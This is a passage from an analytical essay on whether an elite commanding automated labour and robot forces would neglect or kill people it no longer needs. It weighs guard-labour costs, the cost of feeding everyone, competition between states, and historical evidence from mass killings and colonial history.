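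#### Guard labour and the price of suppressing revolt

Guard labour protects property or makes other people obey, rather than producing anything. Bowles and Jayadev (2004), in *Guard Labor*, found that it took up a significant share of the American labour force and that countries with more unequal incomes had more of it. Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, estimate that the American share rose from 19.5 percent in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017. These figures are high because the category includes supervisors and others who keep employees working. Police, prison officers, private guards and active-duty troops make up only about 2 percent of the labour force.

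Most guard labour consists of supervising workers, so most of it would disappear if labour were no longer needed. Armed guards would remain, and an elite surrounded by hungry people might want more of them. Frase (2014) concluded in *Guards, Workers, Machines* that without massive redistribution, guard labour would lock society down. A country's population limits how many guards it can have, but machines could remove that limit.

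Machines have done guard labour before. Bowles and Jayadev describe how American trucking companies installed recorders in the 1980s that logged each lorry's speed and idle time. The companies could read the recorders only after a trip, so they could not use them to plan routes. But the recorders were cheap and gave employers more power over drivers without anyone riding in the cab. Drivers slowed down, which saved the companies fuel, and firms with recorders took business from drivers who owned their own lorries.

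The same calculation can be done for a guard post, which takes a little over four guards to staff around the clock. If each guard costs $40,000 a year, the post costs about $170,000, enough to keep about 155 people alive at $3 a day each. A ruler with human guards would therefore save money by feeding up to 155 people if this made one post unnecessary. If a robot could do the job for $20,000 a year, feeding people would be cheaper only up to 18 of them. But AI might make food cheaper too. If the cost of keeping someone alive fell to about 35 cents a day, feeding 155 people would again cost no more than the robot. The result depends on whether machines cut the cost of guarding faster than the cost of feeding people, which they quite possibly would, because food needs land.

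Surveillance can stop a revolt before it reaches the elite. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying face-recognition technology, and that the purchases quelled it. But those protests took place in a state that still had human police and a growing economy, so the finding is weaker evidence about people who have nothing to lose.

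*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that military AI could let a small group rule by force without citizen soldiers, but added that AI designed to act on human values would be unlikely to stage a coup for an elite. That would protect people only if someone other than the elite chose the AI's values.

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) draws on a model in which rulers share only to prevent revolt. Such rulers would share less and less as suppression became easier. The argument that an elite would neglect people it does not need therefore depends most on the premise that it could suppress any revolt. That premise is far from certain, because the elite would have to trust its machines, and rebels could also use cheap drones.

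### The cost of keeping everyone alive

Carvalho suggests that the elite might see no reason for other people to exist once machines could serve it using less energy than people do. The difference in energy use explains why the elite would stop hiring people, but whether it would want to be rid of them depends on how many resources they would use when they weren't working for it.

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, in 2021 prices adjusted for price differences between countries. Giving that much to 8 billion people would cost about $8.8 trillion a year (8 billion × $3 × 365), or about 5 percent of world output, which is roughly $175 trillion in the same prices. If machines made output ten times larger, the same payments would cost 0.5 percent of it.

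Three dollars a day buys a miserable existence, though. Giving everyone a modest but decent living, at $30 a day, would cost about $88 trillion, or half of present output. If output were ten times larger, the elite could provide this for 5 percent of it, the same share that bare survival would take today.

Extreme poverty today counts strongly against the hope that the rich will look after everybody once it becomes cheap. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. If they fall short by a dollar a day on average, making up the difference would cost about $290 billion a year, or less than 0.2 percent of world output. Stinginess isn't the whole explanation, because wars and bad governments make it hard to reach many of these people.

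#### If land and energy stay scarce

The calculation could also underestimate the cost of keeping people alive. Kulveit and colleagues warn that even if the economy produced more goods overall, AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which solar panels replace farms in region after region because they are more profitable. Machines kill the few people who rebel violently, but most of humanity dies of starvation or other side effects of an economy that does not need people.

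By rough estimate, solar panels could compete with crops for land if electricity use rose a hundredfold. A hectare of panels produces about 700 megawatt-hours a year, so panels on about 0.3 percent of the world's land could supply all the electricity people use today. Ten times as much electricity would take about 3 percent, which would fit in the deserts. A hundred times as much would take about a third of all land, nearly as much as farming uses now. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person, and panels on a plot that size could power about thirty robots drawing 500 watts each.

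So the tenfold growth in the calculation probably wouldn't make food unaffordable by using up land, but growth far beyond that could, if nobody intervened. The owners might also want particular places long before then, such as flat land with water near a power line. But better technology could reduce the land needed to produce food. A Finnish company already makes edible protein from microbes that live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, which takes far less land than growing soybeans. A government could also reserve farmland for food, as many already do through planning laws.

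### Why neglect need not lead to killing

In Frase's scenario, the rich kill the poor out of fear, which fits badly with the premise that the rich could suppress any revolt. If robots could keep the poor out indefinitely at little cost, the poor would be no danger, and killing them would gain the rich only the land and food the poor had used. If the robots might fail, the rich would have reason to fear the poor, but also a good reason to share with them.

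Killing would be most tempting to a group whose advantage was large but temporary. If its robots could win any fight this year, but it expected rebels to have equally good ones in five years, it might strike while it could, as states have sometimes started preventive wars. This is a realistic danger because cheap drones spread quickly. But the group would have to be confident that a massacre would succeed, since the survivors would have strong reason to take revenge.

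An elite that found people costly but harmless could also wait for the population to shrink. Kaczynski's "humane" elite uses propaganda to bring down the birth rate, but birth rates have fallen in many countries without it. South Korean women now have fewer than one child each on average, and if that lasted, each generation would be less than half the size of the one before. Killing people would then save the elite only the cost of supporting them for the rest of their lives. A cruel enough group might still want that saving, but it is a weak motive for anyone even slightly reluctant to kill.

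### Competition between states

The LessWrong post *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment* gives a second version of the argument, in which the pressure comes from rival states. It assumes neither artificial superintelligence (ASI) nor an elite that is cruel or hates people.

The post claims that a state gets its power from its army and its trade, both of which require labour and resources. In the past, a government that killed its own people lost labour and became weaker. Once AI did the work, the post argues, a government would lose nothing by killing them, and it could move the resources that had fed, housed and entertained them to weapons, industry and exports. Since most of today's economy serves people's needs, the writer expects the gain to be "many-fold". If one state did this, the others would have to follow or be overrun. In the comments, the writer explains that the killing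 might mainly consist of driving people off the land and letting them starve, with drones or viruses used against those who resisted.

#### How much would a state gain?

The claim that the gain would be many-fold is probably the weakest part of the argument. Most production serves consumers, but a state can redirect nearly all of it without killing them. At the height of the Second World War, Britain spent about half of its national income on the war and fed its people through rationing. Killing people would free only what they would consume on the tightest rations. At $3 a day, that is a little over 1 percent of output in the United States and 4 or 5 percent in China. Even at 5 percent, killing them would raise the share of output available for power only from 95 to 100 percent.

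Faster growth need not turn this small difference into a large one. Suppose two states have identical economies that would each grow by 30 percent a year if they reinvested all their output. One state starves its people. The other spends a fixed amount on its people every year, equal to 5 percent of its initial output, and reinvests the rest. Its economy grows by 28.5 percent in the first year, but the cost then shrinks as a share of its output. Its output never falls more than 5 percent behind its rival's, a delay of about ten weeks.

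The result is very different if the cost of supporting people rises with the economy, as it might if land became scarcer. If the humane state always had to spend 5 percent of its output on this support, it would be 11 percent smaller than its rival after ten years and 44 percent smaller after fifty. So the competitive version of the argument depends on scarcity at least as much as the domestic one does. It also depends on a very long race that never ends in a settlement or reaches the point where more weapons add little. A hundred more drones may add much less to the defence of a border that already has a million than to one that has none.

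#### Could the ruthless state win?

The post assumes that an advantage in resources would let one state overrun another. One commenter objected that a great power with fewer drones could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The writer replied that the first states to reach this level would probably all be nuclear powers already. This reply weakens the argument, because if the humane states among them also had nuclear weapons, their rival couldn't simply overrun them. Nuclear deterrence may not survive a large enough lead in AI, but a 5 percent lead is far smaller than that. States with neither nuclear weapons nor allies would be in much more danger.

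Other states could also form an alliance to defend themselves. They would not have to attack the ruthless state before it grew too strong, which the post considers and rightly calls unlikely when it means attacking a nuclear power because of a forecast. Three equal states that each spent 5 percent of their resources on their people would together have 2.85 times as much left as one that spent nothing. They could also weaken the ruthless state by refusing to trade with it, since the post itself counts trade as a source of power. States often keep trading with murderous governments, so a boycott would be unreliable, but an alliance against a neighbour that had just killed its own population would be easy to justify.

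Finally, the post treats a state as something that wants power and can do without its people. But the ministers, officers and engineers who would have to organise the killing are part of the population. They would insist on exemptions for themselves and their families, and would have to trust that whoever gave the orders wouldn't withdraw those exemptions later. The commenter who raised nuclear retaliation also thought inertia alone made it unlikely that states would actively kill their own people, but agreed that states might come to see any resources spent on human welfare as resources lost to weapons and supercomputers. Competition could plausibly lead governments to cut spending on welfare for this reason, but it gives them much less reason to commit mass killing.

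### What might still restrain the group

Both versions can fail if something other than fear or need makes the group share. Christiano's main reply to *The benevolence of the butcher* was that a state can tax owners by force, so citizens needn't rely on the owners' kindness. In a democracy, voters would still formally control the state even if their labour were worth nothing. Christiano added that owners have little physical power today either, since nearly everything they have is a legal title and the expectation that the police will uphold it. Machines that reliably did what their designers intended could strengthen a government's control of its army as easily as an owner's control of a factory. He doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers earn about 60 percent of national income instead of nothing.

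The essay's writer answered that institutions might last for a while out of inertia, but that officials and owners would gradually discover what they could get away with. Christiano's argument is stronger where courts and elections work and control the machines from the start. It offers little to people who live under autocracies, more than two-thirds of humanity by the count of V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden. Voters may also be generous only to their fellow citizens. As the essay points out, a fund that paid every American a share of AI profits might leave out foreigners whose jobs American companies had taken over.

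Altruism could support many people if providing for them were cheap. If providing for everyone cost 0.5 percent of output, altruists who received 5 percent of output could pay for it by giving away a tenth of their income. But they would need land to grow food on and permission to deliver it, and the other owners might refuse both. The people in charge may also be less kind than average, particularly if they took power by force.

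Inertia would protect people better against killing than against neglect. Somebody has to order a massacre, and many officials would hesitate to be the first, but neglect requires no such decision. If food prices rose or inflation reduced the value of a basic income, people could starve because the legislature left the law unchanged.

Divisions within the elite could protect ordinary people or endanger them. Frase points out that each rich person would prefer the others to pay for the poor, so support tends to collapse unless a state enforces it. But killing the poor would raise the same problem, because whoever did it would take the risk and the blame while all the owners benefited. Carvalho thinks citizens may have to rely on rivalry between elite factions or on the support of a sympathetic one, and he fears that AI could unite the elite instead. Rival factions would compete for popular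 support only while it was useful to them, for instance because votes still decided who commanded the machines. If they fought each other with robot armies, ordinary people could be killed even if no one targeted them.

Several proposals try to give people leverage that doesn't depend on their work. Carvalho would choose some legislators by lot, limit how much of the economy one person or company can control, and have more countries develop AI of their own. *The benevolence of the butcher* suggests giving every citizen part of a cryptographic key that the machines require before they accept an order. Large numbers of people acting together could then bring the country to a halt, though no individual could do so alone. Its writer admits not knowing how to make this work. The proposal still addresses the right problem, because a seat in the legislature or a share in an AI fund is worth little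 if the machines don't obey the legislature or the courts.

### The owners could lose their property too

The argument so far treats the owners and the state as one elite. Borretti separates them in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* and argues that the state would dispossess the rich as well. He pictures a pyramid with machines doing all the work at the bottom, the state at the top and a thin layer of owners in between who do not work, fight or govern. In his scenario, a state at war for its survival demands the owners' planes and factories. The owners sue, and the state arrests them and takes their shares. The machines go on doing the same jobs for new owners.

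Borretti considers the objection that states which respect property do better than those that seize it. He replies that this is because people work less hard if they expect the state to take what they produce, whereas machines would keep working, like bees after the keeper has taken the honey. This is a good answer about effort, but it ignores what the owners might do before the seizure. People who expected to lose everything could move their assets abroad or try to take control of the state while politicians still needed their money and engineers.

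Governments have dispossessed very rich people without automated police or armies. In October 2003 Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man. His wealth had given him newspapers, lawyers and friends abroad, but no control over the police. He spent ten years in prison, and a state-owned company acquired most of his oil business.

If Borretti is right, the elite in the domestic argument would be much smaller than 10,000 owners and might include only those who could give orders to the machine forces. Fewer people would have to agree to a massacre, so there would be less chance that one of them objected. But a state that could take the machines from their owners could also use them to support everybody, as Christiano proposed, if citizens still controlled the state. Owners therefore have a selfish reason to defend courts and elections now, because a ruler who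 could safely starve the poor could also safely take the owners' property. They may not act on it, like most of Russia's other tycoons, who kept quiet after Khodorkovsky's arrest and held on to their companies.

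## What research on mass killing says about the argument

Nobody has lived in a society where machines made everyone's labour unnecessary, but many governments have ruled over groups whose labour they could do without, and some of them killed those groups. Between 80 and 200 million people have died in mass killings since 1900, according to *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022). The range is wide because records are poor and scholars disagree about which deaths to count. By comparison, about 34 million soldiers died in battle in the twentieth century.

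This history can be used to test two premises behind the fear of an elite with automated armies and police. One is that ordinary people have been safe partly because rulers needed their work. The other is that rulers who wanted to kill more people couldn't find enough others to carry out the killings.

### What a ruling group gains and loses by killing

In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) built an economic model in which killing leaves fewer people to share a country's wealth but also fewer to produce it. They predict that mass killing is most likely where natural resources bring in large rents (income above the cost of extraction), the population is polarised, institutions constrain how rulers share the rents, and labour produces little.

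In a much simpler version of this trade-off, a country has 100 people, 60 in the ruling group and 40 in a minority. Oil earns 1,000 a year, and the constitution gives each person an equal share of 10. The ruling group also takes 12 a year in tax from each minority member's work. Killing the minority would bring the ruling group 400 more a year in oil money but lose it 480 in tax, so even a completely ruthless group would end up poorer. If each minority member's work yielded only 2 in tax, the lost tax would be 80, and the group would gain 320 a year, before the costs of the killing itself.

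That tax would fall to zero if labour were no longer needed, which makes the model look alarming. But the gain from killing in this example comes entirely from the minority's right to a share of the oil money. Rulers who could keep all the money anyway would gain nothing by killing people who receive none of it. The motive is strongest for rulers who can carry out a massacre but can't stop the payments, perhaps because they expect to lose the next election. An elite in full control of machine forces could stop paying and let people go without.

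Rulers may also want land that people are living on. Around 2000, Sudanese government troops and allied militias attacked villages near new oilfields in the south and drove out tens of thousands of farmers and herders. The oil industry needed their land but needed few of them as workers.

Esteban and his co-authors tested their predictions on data about countries and about individual ethnic groups, and both datasets supported the one about oil, gas and diamonds. The data on groups are valuable because a comparison of countries might only show that countries with oil tend to have bad governments. The prediction about labour is harder to test because countries where labour produces little are poor, and often also have weak courts and a recent civil war. Other researchers have found little robust evidence that a country's overall level of development affects its risk of mass atrocities. The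 study is therefore better evidence that natural resources raise the risk of mass killing than that productive labour lowers it.

### Colonies that wanted land and colonies that wanted workers

Colonial history is a more direct comparison. The Australian scholar Patrick Wolfe distinguished colonies that relied on Indigenous people's labour from settler colonies, whose founders mainly wanted the land. British officials in India depended on peasants to grow crops and pay taxes, whereas sheep farmers in Australia wanted pasture, and the people already living there were in the way. Wolfe argued that settler colonies depend on eliminating native societies, by which he meant expelling and forcibly assimilating people as well as killing them.

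Carvalho cites Wolfe and calls the devastation of Indigenous societies the closest precedent for his worst case, closer than any earlier wave of automation.

California changed from one kind of colony towards the other within a few years. Under Mexican rule, its ranchers relied on Native workers. The gold rush that began in 1848 brought several hundred thousand newcomers, who wanted the land and could do most of the work themselves. By the early 1870s the Native population had fallen from about 150,000 to about 30,000. Disease and hunger caused many of the deaths, but settlers and militias also killed thousands of people, and the state paid for some of the militia campaigns. This largely fits Wolfe's contrast, but state law also let settlers force Native people to work for them, and slave raiders killed parents to take their children.

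In German South West Africa, now Namibia, officials argued openly about the value of labour. The Herero rose against German rule in 1904, and General Lothar von Trotha set out to destroy them. The colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, objected that the colony needed them as cattle herders and labourers. Trotha prevailed, and his troops drove the Herero into a desert and cut them off from water. Tens of thousands died. The German government withdrew his extermination order after about two months, and the army then put survivors into forced-labour camps, where about half the prisoners died.

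Many colonies fall between Wolfe's two types. White settlers in South Africa took most of the land but needed Africans to work on it and in the mines. They impoverished the African majority and denied it the vote, but the African population still grew. The comparison with Australia suggests that being needed as workers saved people from extermination but gave them little other protection.

### Useful people who died anyway

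Workers have little protection if their masters can cheaply replace them. The wealth of the French sugar colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, depended entirely on enslaved workers, but planters worked many of them to death, partly because they could buy more. Traders brought roughly 800,000 Africans to the colony, but only about half a million enslaved people lived there in 1790. Traders brought about 400,000 Africans to what became the United States, where the enslaved population grew to nearly four million by 1860. Climate, disease and the brutal work of growing sugar explain part of the difference, but American planters also had to rely on births after a ban on importing enslaved people took effect in 1808.

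Some governments have killed people they badly needed. Leader Maynard gives the example of Stalin's purge of the Red Army in the 1930s, which left it severely weakened when Germany invaded in 1941. By February 1942, Germany had let about two million Soviet prisoners of war die, mostly of hunger, cold and disease, although German industry was already short of workers. The German government soon had to bring in millions of foreign civilians to work.

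According to the Holocaust Historical Society's *German Police Battalion 101*, German policemen came to the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942 with orders to send Jewish men of working age to labour camps and shoot the women, children, elderly and sick on the spot. Many Jews kept alive for their labour were killed later. In November 1943 the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in two days, most of them from labour camps, including people who had been making uniforms for the German army. After uprisings in the Warsaw ghetto and at two death camps, SS leaders feared that the workers would revolt too.

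In these cases rulers acted on hatred or on what they took to be a threat, rather than weighing a worker's output against the cost of food, as the economic model assumes. Either motive could outweigh a great deal of useful work. People's labour has therefore protected them best from rulers who mainly wanted wealth. They would lose that protection if machines took over the work, though it never helped them much against leaders like Stalin or Himmler.

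### The policemen who could decline

The men at Józefów belonged to Reserve Police Battalion 101, from Hamburg. Browning (1991) describes such battalions as units of about 500 men, whose rank and file were civilians the army considered too old for the front. Before the shooting began, Battalion 101's commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. The others rounded up the Jews of Józefów, and by evening they had shot about 1,500 people.

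More men dropped out once the shooting had started, but too few to stop it. In *Ordinary Men*, an excerpt from his 1992 book, Browning (2024) estimates that perhaps 10 percent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not become killers. Wilson Quarterly's *Why Did 'Ordinary' Germans Kill Jews?* gives the battalion's toll as 38,000 Jews killed and 45,000 deported to the death camp at Treblinka. Most of the 38,000 died in the November 1943 massacres, in which other units also took part. Decades later, many of the men told investigators that they had not heard Trapp's offer or could not remember it, and one said that he had been a coward.

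Even if far more of the policemen had refused, the people of Józefów might not have been saved. If four in five had refused, the remaining hundred would each have had to shoot fifteen people. They would have struggled to also surround the village and search its houses, but Trapp's superiors could have sent another battalion.

Browning considers brutalisation by war, racism, careerism, obedience, indoctrination and conformity, and finds that each explains the killing to some degree, but none without qualification. The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen argued instead that the men killed because, like most Germans of the time, they believed that exterminating Jews was just. Their dispute bears on how much an elite would gain from machine forces. If conformity and obedience were enough, an elite could probably find people to kill almost anyone, and machines would add little. If the killers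 had to hate their victims first, an elite that wanted to kill its own unemployed compatriots might find few volunteers, and obedient machines would make a much bigger difference. Browning's evidence that men killed to avoid looking weak in front of their comrades is persuasive, but those comrades had already been exposed to years of antisemitic propaganda.

### How many people a mass killing needs

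Valentino (2013), in *Final Solutions*, studied mass killings of at least 50,000 people within five years, including those under Stalin and Mao, in the Rwandan genocide and in Guatemala's war against guerrillas. He found that a small group of powerful leaders usually instigated the killing, often without the active support of the wider society. In his view, they used mass killing as a strategy to hold on to power, defeat an insurgency or solve another problem important to them. He therefore thinks prevention should concentrate on disarming those leaders and removing them from power.

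In a review of the book, also titled *Final Solutions*, Stanton objects that this explanation is weakest for genocide. A leader may plan a genocide rationally, but that doesn't explain why he wanted it. The Jews threatened Germany only in Hitler's imagination. Stanton puts more weight on nationalism, racism and religious hatred, which leaders share with many of their followers.

A small group can start a mass killing that many people carry out, as happened in Rwanda in 1994. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part, perhaps one in six adult Hutu men. Leader Maynard also gives society a larger role than Valentino does, arguing that mass killing generally needs large parts of society to support it or acquiesce in it for months or years. The two positions are closer than they look, because a government doesn't need people to be enthusiastic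 if they don't interfere. But Leader Maynard adds that only a small minority of perpetrators seem to have killed reluctantly under threat of death, which would mean that rulers have seldom had to force people to kill.

Governments have already used technology to carry out mass killings with fewer killers. The SS turned to gas partly because shooting women and children at close range distressed its men. About 30 Germans and 100 auxiliary guards ran Treblinka, where they murdered more than 800,000 people in little over a year. They forced Jewish prisoners to do much of the work and relied on railwaymen, clerks and police across occupied Europe to deliver the victims.

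The Germans had plenty of men willing to shoot people, but they sometimes lacked these helpers to find the victims and hand them over. When the Germans tried to seize Denmark's Jews in October 1943, Danes hid them and ferried more than 7,000 to Sweden, and the Germans caught fewer than 500. Bulgaria, a German ally, handed over more than 11,000 Jews from territory it had occupied, but after protests from politicians and bishops it refused to deport about 48,000 of its own.

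Machines might matter less at the moment of killing than in the weeks before it. A government with good surveillance and robots that could search houses would depend less on police who knew the neighbourhood and on neighbours willing to inform. It could also keep a massacre secret for longer. In August 1941, after relatives and clergy had found out and protested, the Nazis officially halted their programme of gassing disabled patients, which had killed about 70,000 people. The protests succeeded only in part, because staff went on killing patients less openly.

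Machines would reduce the number of people the organisers had to persuade, perhaps from tens of thousands to a few dozen, but someone would still have to want the killing.

### What usually comes first

Most wars do not lead to mass killing. Leader Maynard cites research finding that states have targeted civilians in a fifth to a third of all wars. To find out why some conflicts lead to mass killing, the political scientist Barbara Harff compared 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or political mass murder followed in 35 of them, or 28 percent.

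In her 2003 study, an earlier mass killing in the same country and an autocratic government each more than tripled the odds of mass killing. Tripling the odds would raise a 10 percent risk to 25 percent. The odds were about two and a half times as high if the rulers had an ideology that excluded some group, if they came mostly from an ethnic minority, or if the country traded little with others. Larger upheavals also carried more risk. The model's risk estimates, based on all six factors, ranged from about 3 to 90 percent, and it classified 74 percent of the cases correctly. It applies only to countries already in serious trouble.

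Harff's final list has no measure of how much rulers needed people's work, so it can't show that labour is irrelevant. It does suggest that a stable democracy with no recent massacres would start at low risk even if most of its people had no jobs. Automation might raise that risk indirectly, by helping someone overthrow the democracy or by letting the country make everything at home and stop trading. Harff saw trade partly as a sign that a government respects international rules, and an elite that needed nothing from abroad would have less reason to respect them.

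Leader Maynard tries to explain how ideology and crisis work together. He argues that the dangerous ideas are mostly extreme versions of ordinary thinking about security. Hardliners describe civilians as a threat, accuse them of serious crimes and deny that they belong to the community. They praise killing as tough and dutiful, promise that it will bring great benefits, and insist that there is no alternative. The violence that follows is almost always far out of proportion to any real danger, and it can create new dangers. In Guatemala, for example, the army's massacres of Maya villagers drove many survivors to join the guerrillas.

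This weakens the reassurance that an armed elite would have no reason to kill people whom its robots could easily keep out. Past rulers have killed people who posed no danger to them. An elite protected by robots might still believe that the hungry people outside were plotting against it, especially if it had treated them badly enough to expect revenge. The outsiders' poverty and idleness alone would probably not convince it of a plot, but a failed uprising or a few assassinations could.

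### Why oil states look after most of their citizens

Many governments today depend on oil or gas revenue and need little work from their citizens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper proposing a tax on AI use, say that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil and that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty". They say this is because such states no longer have an incentive to look after their people, and they expect governments that depend on AI taxes to lose that incentive too.

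The claim is wrong about two of the three countries. Saudi Arabia and Oman give citizens free schooling and health care, and both have employed a large share of their citizens in government jobs. In 2010 the United Nations ranked Oman first among 135 countries for its progress in human development since 1970, when it depended mainly on oil and gas throughout. Venezuela fits the claim much better, since a 2021 university survey classed more than 90 percent of its households as poor. But Venezuelans had been much better off when oil made up a similar share of exports, so dependence on oil can't be the whole explanation.

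The Gulf monarchies are generous partly out of fear. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, jobs and benefits. An elite with obedient machine forces would have less to fear. The Gulf rulers also share a religion and often a tribe with many of their citizens, rely on them to staff the army, and have enough oil per citizen to support them. Equatorial Guinea also has a small population and a lot of oil, but its ruling family has grown rich while many people remain very poor.

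In Qatar, foreigners make up close to 90 percent of the population and do most of the work. The state would stop functioning without them, but it gives them far less than it gives its citizens and can deport them. Citizenship has brought people there much more than their usefulness has. This is encouraging for citizens of rich countries if their jobs disappear, but less so for people in countries that own none of the machines.

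Carvalho mentions another group that lost its usefulness, Japan's samurai, whose swordsmanship was no match for conscripts with rifles. Their hereditary stipends took up about a third of the new government's revenue in the early 1870s. The government converted the stipends into bonds in 1876, which left many samurai poorer, and crushed a rebellion by some of them in 1877. It did not try to exterminate the rest. Former samurai ran the government, and the others could still find work as officials, teachers and policemen.

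### Where the comparison breaks

The samurai could find other work because the economy still needed people. Every historical economy did, even where rulers had no use for a particular group. California's settlers could do without Native workers because they had other workers. The Khmer Rouge killed or starved roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people in the late 1970s, but they needed the survivors to grow rice. No government has ever been able to function without people's labour, so past restraint towards the majority is weak evidence about how a government would behave if it could.

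The settlers also differed from a small elite with robots in that there were hundreds of thousands of them, and each family wanted its own farm or mining claim. Ten thousand robot owners would want far fewer farms, though their machines might need land for power. Disease also did much of the damage in the colonies, often before settlers arrived in large numbers, and an elite with machines would not bring new diseases unless it chose to.

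Another difference from past mass killings is a reason to doubt that an elite would kill almost everyone. Perpetrators have nearly always claimed to be defending one group against another, which won them much of their support. Such an elite could claim to be defending only itself. It could do without popular support if its machines were reliable enough, but its members would still have to see their own relatives, former colleagues and neighbours as enemies.

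They would find this much easier with people they already saw as outsiders. Bulgaria protected its own Jews but handed over the Jews in the lands it had occupied, and Qatar provides for its citizens but not for the workers it brings in. If labour were no longer needed, the first people in danger would probably be foreigners, despised minorities and people in conquered territory, and the danger would be greatest during a war.
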